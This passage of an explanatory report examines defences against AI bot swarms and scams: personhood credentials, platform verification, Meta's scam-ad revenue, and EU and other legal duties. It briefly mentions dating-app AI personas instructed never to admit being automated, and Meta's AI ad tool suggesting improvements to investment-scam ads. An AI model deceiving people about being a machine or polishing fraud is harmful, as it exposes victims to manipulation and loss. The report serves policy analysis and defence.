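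An honest user pays for an account once and may keep it for ten years, while a swarm's operator has to keep paying for new ones. This makes a high entry fee fairer than it looks, though $5 is still a lot of money for many people.

Sellers of cheap engagement would be hurt most. In a 2022 study, €10 (just over $10) bought about 200 comments on a typical post, or roughly 5 cents each. If 1,000 accounts cost $1,500 a month, each has to sell about 30 comments a month to cover its costs. At $11,000, each has to sell 220, which would also make it easier to notice. The opponent of the dam, with 200 accounts, would see her monthly bill rise from $300 to $2,200 and might well give up.

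A romance scammer could recover the $11,000 from a single victim with savings, and a state could easily afford an extra $9,500 a month. Higher prices would therefore drive out many small operators but leave those with the most money or the most to gain. To stop them, a platform needs a limit that they can't easily pay to get around.

### How a personhood credential works

*Proof of personhood* is evidence that an account belongs to a distinct human being, ideally without revealing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a digital certificate for this purpose. Its issuer could be a government, a company or a charity. The credential works as follows:

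1. **Enrolment.** A person shows an issuer that they are human and have not had a credential from it before. A state might give one to each holder of a tax number, for example. The issuer keeps as little information as possible.
2. **Storage.** The credential stays on the person's own device.
3. **Use.** When a website asks for proof, the device sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic message which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site learns that the visitor has a valid credential and, if it needs to know, that nobody has used that credential there before.
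4. **Renewal.** The credential expires, or its holder has to confirm from time to time that they still have it, which limits the value of stolen and sold ones.

Each site knows the holder by a different pseudonym. A standard way to do this is to calculate

pseudonym = *F*(secret, site)

where only the holder's device knows the secret, and *F* is a function that nobody can run backwards. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one site, so a forum can refuse a second account or keep out somebody it has banned. A dating app would see a different pseudonym. Even if the forum, the app and the issuer shared all their records, they couldn't use the credential to tell that both accounts belonged to one person.

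The proposal assumes that AI can't pass for a person offline and can't break the best cryptography. Because of the first assumption, enrolment needs some step in the physical world, such as visiting an office or using a passport that once required a visit. The second assumption depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard, so it needs checking again as AI improves.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who counts as a person online. This weakens the limit on accounts per person, because someone could get a credential from each issuer. If a site accepts three issuers and allows three accounts per credential, one person can have nine accounts, and an operator needs 112 people to run 1,000. This is still a far tighter limit than phone numbers provide.

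Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the iris-scanning project World. The paper states that it doesn't endorse World or any other particular system.

### How the alternatives compare

| Check | What it shows | Limit on accounts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | Somebody controls a phone number | Very weak |
| Passkey | Somebody unlocked a device | None |
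| Paid verification | Somebody paid | Only the price |
| Photo of an ID with a selfie | A face appears to match a document | Fairly strong if the images are genuine |
| Government identity wallet | Whatever its design reveals | Strong if it allows one credential each |
| Iris scan | These eyes have not enrolled before | Strong |

A *passkey* is a cryptographic key that replaces a password and that the user typically unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Passkeys protect well against stolen passwords, but one person can create them for many accounts. If each check took 30 seconds, one worker could approve 1,000 accounts in a little over eight hours and then hand them to AI agents. Adler and colleagues similarly object that hardware security keys are not scarce enough to show that two users are different people.

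Paid verification adds a fee to the running cost *m*. With an invented fee of $8 a month, the swarm with cheap accounts would cost $9,500 instead of $1,500. The effect is much smaller if accounts that don't pay can still post, because the operator can then buy badges for only a few leading accounts.

Requiring photos of identity documents limits accounts better, but it reveals users' identities to the site, and a leak could expose everyone who complied. AI can produce a convincing selfie with a false driving licence, and criminals already sell photos of real people holding their passports.

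A *government identity wallet* is a phone app that holds official documents. How much privacy it gives users depends on its design. Estonia's identity card lets people sign contracts online, but it isn't meant to hide which cardholder is acting. By 2024 British Columbia was issuing something closer to a personhood credential, and the European Union was developing wallets with privacy protections. Wallets have an advantage over a new scheme because many people already have the documents.

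World uses a device called the Orb, which photographs a person's face and irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. People without documents can enroll if they can reach an Orb. World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, far more than similar projects but too few for a large social network to require all its users to enroll.

### What platforms have introduced

Reddit, where the Zurich researchers ran their experiment, announced checks for suspicious accounts in March 2026. Accounts that show signs of automation must prove that a person is behind them, and Reddit may restrict those that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The company said most users would never see a check. It started with passkeys and Face ID as verification methods and was considering World ID. Permitted bots get an "[APP]" label.

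Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wants outside services to check that users are human, so that Reddit doesn't learn who they are and the service doesn't learn what they post, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bot activity*. Personhood credentials have a similar aim. But the passkeys and Face ID that Reddit started with show only that somebody was present, and the Zurich team could have passed such a check on each of its accounts. Reddit's least preferred method is government ID, which some countries and American states may require for age checks, as Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) reports.

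In October 2026 Huffman also said that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience", according to *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* (McKay, 2026). A swarm already needs accounts to post, so the change mostly affects people who read without an account.

X has relied more on payment, and Elon Musk gave fighting bots as one reason for introducing paid subscriptions. *X under Musk's leadership*, a study of the platform after he bought it, found no significant change in coordinated activity and an increase in active bot-like accounts. The result is discouraging, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of paid verification, because Musk changed many other things at the same time. Its data also predate the 2024 election.

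Companies have been able to use World in Zoom calls since October 2026, according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026). The system compares the face image from the Orb with a live selfie and frames from the call. If all three match, the participant's picture gets a "Human" badge. World promotes the feature by citing the case of Arup, an engineering firm where an employee transferred $25.6 million after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake.

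The Zoom badge addresses impersonation, which is a different problem from one operator running 1,000 accounts. The badge lasts 24 hours after a single check, and an employer can extend that to 30 days, so it may not show who is on a later call. Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are among the first firms to try it, but World named no bank as a customer. Some of the early partners or their sister companies had bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is weak evidence that the product works.

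There is little evidence yet of what any of these checks has achieved. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026), but that number would rise if Reddit got better at finding bots or if operators made more of them. A more useful measure would be the black-market price of a Reddit account that has passed the check. If it rose well above the price of an unchecked account, the check would at least be raising operators' costs.

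### Who could lose access or anonymity

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A credential based on government papers would exclude many of them, including refugees. Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can accept other evidence, and that sites can require the credential for extra features but not for the basic service.

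Keeping the basic service open to unverified accounts reduces the harm, but it also lets swarms operate there. If readers treat unverified accounts like any others, a swarm's operator doesn't need credentials. But if readers or ranking systems discount those accounts, real people without credentials lose influence too. A site could reduce this problem by requiring a credential only where the number of people matters most, such as in a poll, and letting anyone join the discussion.

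For dissidents, the credential would be much safer than uploading a passport, because the cryptography would stop a government from using it to trace their posts. But websites can still track people through their browsers, and a dishonest site might ask for a passport while pretending to renew the credential. A government could also deny credentials to its opponents or keep an independent issuer's equipment out of the country. Its supporters could then dismiss the unverified critics as bots.

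People also have to believe they are anonymous. Few users can check a zero-knowledge proof, and someone who risks prison for a post may reasonably distrust one. A site with many users under authoritarian governments should therefore be especially reluctant to make any credential compulsory.

### Rented credentials and dishonest issuers

A swarm operator who can't forge a credential could pay people for theirs. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI, if sites don't limit how often somebody can use a credential.

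World's experience suggests that the price of borrowing someone's proof of personhood could be low. Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there because it had obtained consent by offering people cryptocurrency. The Philippine privacy regulator also found that such payments had unduly influenced people, as Torpey reports. Someone who will have their eyes scanned for a modest reward might also lend out the resulting credential. Scam compounds wouldn't have to pay, since they could force their captives to enrol.

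However, people are harder to replace than SIM cards. Suppose a site allows one account per credential, bans each fake account after two weeks and doesn't let a banned credential be used again. An operator with 1,000 accounts then needs 2,000 new people every month. At an invented price of $20 each, the swarm would cost $41,000 a month, and the operator would have to find 24,000 people in a year, any of whom might reveal the scheme. Allowing nine accounts per person would cut the number of people needed to about a ninth. A state could still afford this, but it would lose much of the secrecy and convenience that make AI agents attractive.

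Making false accounts costly depends on bans that last. If people can easily replace a personhood credential, they can sell the old one and get another. If replacement is too difficult, somebody who loses a phone may be locked out of important services. Issuers will have to accept some resale and some lockouts.

An issuer could also cheat. A government that runs influence operations could issue credentials to thousands of people who don't exist, and the privacy protections would make these fake people hard to tell from real citizens. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, which should work reasonably well for a company that needs its customers' trust but less well for a hostile state. Sites could refuse that state's credentials, but that would exclude its honest citizens unless another issuer serves them.

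Private issuers also have power, because they may choose which sites to support. Regulators have objected to how much data World collects. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". World says users keep their images on their phones and points to its open-source code. This partly answers the objection about storage, but not the one about paying people to enrol.

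### AI assistants with a person behind them

A personhood credential doesn't show who wrote a post. Its holder can verify an account and then let an AI agent run it, which may be legitimate. Schroeder and colleagues note that disclosed assistants could help people take part in public life when they lack time or don't speak the language well. A rule that only humans may write posts would exclude these people, and a platform would struggle to enforce it.

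Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could carry proof that a real person is behind it, without naming that person. If the agent broke the rules, the site could suspend that person's right to verify other agents. World's October 2026 products include verification for AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Reddit labels permitted bots as automated, but the label alone doesn't show whether ten such accounts have the same owner.

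Sites could therefore let people use agents while counting all of one person's agents together. In an online auction, for example, a seller might have ten agents bid on his own lamp to make it look popular. If all ten carried the same pseudonym for that site, the auction house could see that one person was behind the bids without learning his name.

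## Legal duties and commercial incentives of platforms

A platform has less reason to remove false accounts if it makes money from them. Schroeder and colleagues point out that false accounts raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and that users who can't recognise a convincing bot won't leave because of it. The incentive is limited because advertisers who discover that bots are viewing their ads will want to pay less. Platforms profit more directly from scam advertising, because the scammer is their customer.

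### What Meta earns from scam advertising

In November 2025 Reuters began publishing figures from Meta's internal documents in a series that won a Pulitzer Prize (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. That figure includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so it overstates the income from scams alone. A narrower estimate found that Meta showed users about 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

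Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but wouldn't give it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That could mean there were fewer scam ads, but it could also mean that people stopped reporting them because they got no response. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers' messages.

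Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more for their ads. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the higher prices reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue, so they may have helped users. But under the 95% threshold, an advertiser with a 90% chance of being a fraudster could keep buying ads.

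In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. That is about 4% of the $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. Stone said the 0.15% was not a hard limit.

Meta's experience in China suggests it could have removed many more of these ads. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered its closure.

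### Disclosure under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that talks to people to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated content. Professional users of AI must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

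These transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the only grace period, for marking the output of systems already on the market, ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

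The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the rule to bots on social networks. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, and should also say that it is artificial when asked. The dating-app personas instructed never to admit being automated would not meet this standard if they talked to people in the EU.

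A hidden operator will ignore Article 50's disclosure rule, because disclosure would ruin the operation. The article doesn't explicitly cover an AI model by itself, so the developer of an open-weight model may have no duty under it. Somebody who builds a swarm around that model becomes the provider and is then responsible for disclosing the use of AI. The authorities would have to find that person before imposing a fine, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to pay one.

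The rule also leaves gaps for operators who are easier to find:

- **Human senders:** If a worker reviews a chatbot's reply and sends it, the recipient is not interacting directly with AI. Many scam compounds work this way.
- **Likes and shares:** GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, written before the guidelines, warned that it was unclear whether agents' likes and shares need labels. The guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange, which fits a reply better than a like.
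- **Research:** The Act exempts systems used solely for scientific research. A company caught running undisclosed agents might claim to be doing research, as IntelEye did.
- **Platforms:** A platform that only carries other people's AI content has no duty under Article 50 to label it.

The rule should work better against companies with a registered address and European customers. Such a company might decide that secretly automated accounts are not worth the risk of a fine.

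### Risk duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. To establish a breach of these duties, the European Commission has to show that a platform's assessment or precautions were inadequate, not just that a swarm got past its defences.

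Romania's 2024 presidential election was an early test of the DSA. On 6 December the country's constitutional court annulled the first round. The court relied partly on intelligence findings that Russian influence operations had manipulated social media to promote the nationalist candidate Călin Georgescu, according to the DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. Eleven days later the Commission opened proceedings to determine whether TikTok had done enough to protect its recommendation system from coordinated false accounts and automated manipulation, according to The Diplomat's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024).

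The Commission was still investigating TikTok in January 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). The investigation may already have had some effect, since TikTok announced measures that included a team of 120 experts for Romanian elections. But Dan Barna, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, complained that Europe needed rapid responses rather than findings after the event.

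The Commission took even longer over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and announced its preliminary finding on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess the risk properly or to put measures in place to detect fake accounts created to post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically. The Commission wants Meta to know who its advertisers are, for example by verifying them, and to exchange warnings with banks.

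Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. The company can still contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

A slow ruling is more useful against scams than against election interference. Scam ads appear every day, so better checks in 2027 would still protect people, but they would come too late for the original Romanian vote.

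However, the delay weakens the threat of a fine. The maximum is 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $9.9 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue. If a quarter of the $7 billion a year that Meta earns from the most suspicious ads comes from the EU (a share invented for this example), Meta would have earned about $4.5 billion from those ads there in the 31 months since the case began. The fine would have to be nearly half the maximum just to cancel that income.

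### Who pays the victim

Neither the AI Act nor the DSA entitles fraud victims to an automatic refund. In October 2024 Britain began requiring banks to refund most people tricked by scammers into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half, which gives the first a reason to question unusual transfers and the second a reason to close money mules' accounts.

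The British scheme covers only transfers within the UK. It doesn't help someone who moves their savings to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then sends the money to a scammer, as can happen in romance-baiting. The platform where the fraud began pays nothing. Yet according to Reuters, a British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of all payment scam losses in 2023.

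Other schemes divide the cost of fraud differently. Singapore's, which began in December 2024, makes banks and phone companies pay for some phishing losses if they have neglected their duties, but it doesn't cover victims who sent the money themselves. Australia passed a law in 2025 that can make platforms liable too, once the government designates their industry. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules that would let banks that refund victims recover the money from platforms that left the fraudulent content up after a warning.

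Liability for scam losses in Europe and Britain alone could cost Meta about as much as verifying every advertiser worldwide. Meta estimated that having to cover users' losses in those markets could cost it up to $9.3 billion. Worldwide verification would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue ($7.9 billion on its 2024 figures).

Taiwan provides evidence that a large enough penalty changes a platform's behaviour, although it used fines rather than refunds. In 2024 Taiwan required large platforms to verify all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply. Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads then fell by 96% and impersonation ads by 94%.

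In Meta's own tests, verification had a smaller effect, immediately reducing scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the ministry counted particular types of scam and Taiwan introduced other measures at the same time, including its own AI system for scanning ads.

Some of the harm also moved to other countries, because Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often to users there, which recovered much of the lost revenue. When Horwitz tested the system with ads promising a 10% weekly return, he couldn't show them in Taiwan or Singapore, but they reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Meta's AI tool also suggested improvements to the ads, with lines such as "start earning a steady weekly income with our proven system".

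Advertiser verification can't stop scammers who don't buy ads. Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users faced 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, including fake dating profiles, and 15 billion scam ads a day. Scams by AI agents that befriend strangers are the unpaid kind. Making platforms liable for victims' losses could cover both kinds, though platforms may struggle to tell which conversations led to a payment elsewhere.

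### The commercial measures proposed in *Science*

Schroeder and colleagues expect political resistance to regulation, so they also propose three ways to make manipulation less profitable.

One measure would stop platforms from earning money from posts spread by malicious swarms. This would remove the conflict of interest, but only for swarms that the platform had identified. It could even give the platform a reason not to look for swarms, unless it also had to give up past earnings from swarms exposed later. The measure would do little to discourage a government or a romance scammer, whose rewards don't come from the platform.

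**Discounting false engagement.** A platform would give likes and shares from suspected swarm accounts less weight when it ranks posts and when it splits revenue with people who post. It would not need to be certain about any account, because it could multiply each like by the probability that it is genuine. In the earlier example of a detector whose flags were right 8.7% of the time, a like from a flagged account would keep 91% of its weight. If the account was still flagged after the second check, when 94% of flags were right, the like would keep 6%. Genuine users who were wrongly flagged would lose less than from a ban, but they might never find out that their likes counted for less.

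If platforms published independently audited figures for how much of their activity comes from bots, advertisers could refuse to pay for false audiences. The auditors would need a common method, because otherwise a platform that searched harder for bots would look worse than one that barely tried.

They would also need to choose their own samples. Meta's staff learned which search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads in its public Ad Library, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Stone replied, correctly, that this also removed the ads from the platform. But the deletions made the problem look smaller than it was, because scams that the regulators were unlikely to find could stay up.

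### Objections to stricter rules

Governments can misuse a law against false accounts. Schroeder and colleagues warn that officials might enforce such a law selectively, and that domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of misleading information. Romania's controversial election annulment shows how much can depend on an official finding of manipulation. The AI Act also lets the authorities use undisclosed AI agents in criminal investigations if other laws authorise it, so Europeans have to trust that those laws define crime narrowly.

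Partly for this reason, Schroeder and colleagues suggest enforcing the rules by excluding noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. But this would give a few large companies power over their competitors, and a government could privately pressure those companies. A fine that a court can review seems safer.

Requiring identity checks for advertisers threatens anonymity less than requiring them for everyone who posts, because a dissident can stay anonymous on a platform that checks only the people who buy ads. The risk would grow if platforms, fearing liability, demanded identity documents from all users.

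The cost of compliance could also drive out small platforms. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, and a small forum would probably find it harder than Meta to pay for detection staff and audits. The DSA's risk duties exempt platforms below a threshold of 45 million users, but this leaves swarm operators smaller platforms to move to. A swarm may also have more influence in a small forum than on a national platform.

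In the United States, the First Amendment limits what lawmakers can require. The Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995, so courts would probably strike down a law that made every political account reveal its owner. In 2024 the Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to show in its feed can be protected speech. Congress might therefore struggle to order platforms to give suspected bots less weight, though platforms can choose to do so themselves. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, but Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress would probably have to change that law to make platforms refund victims.
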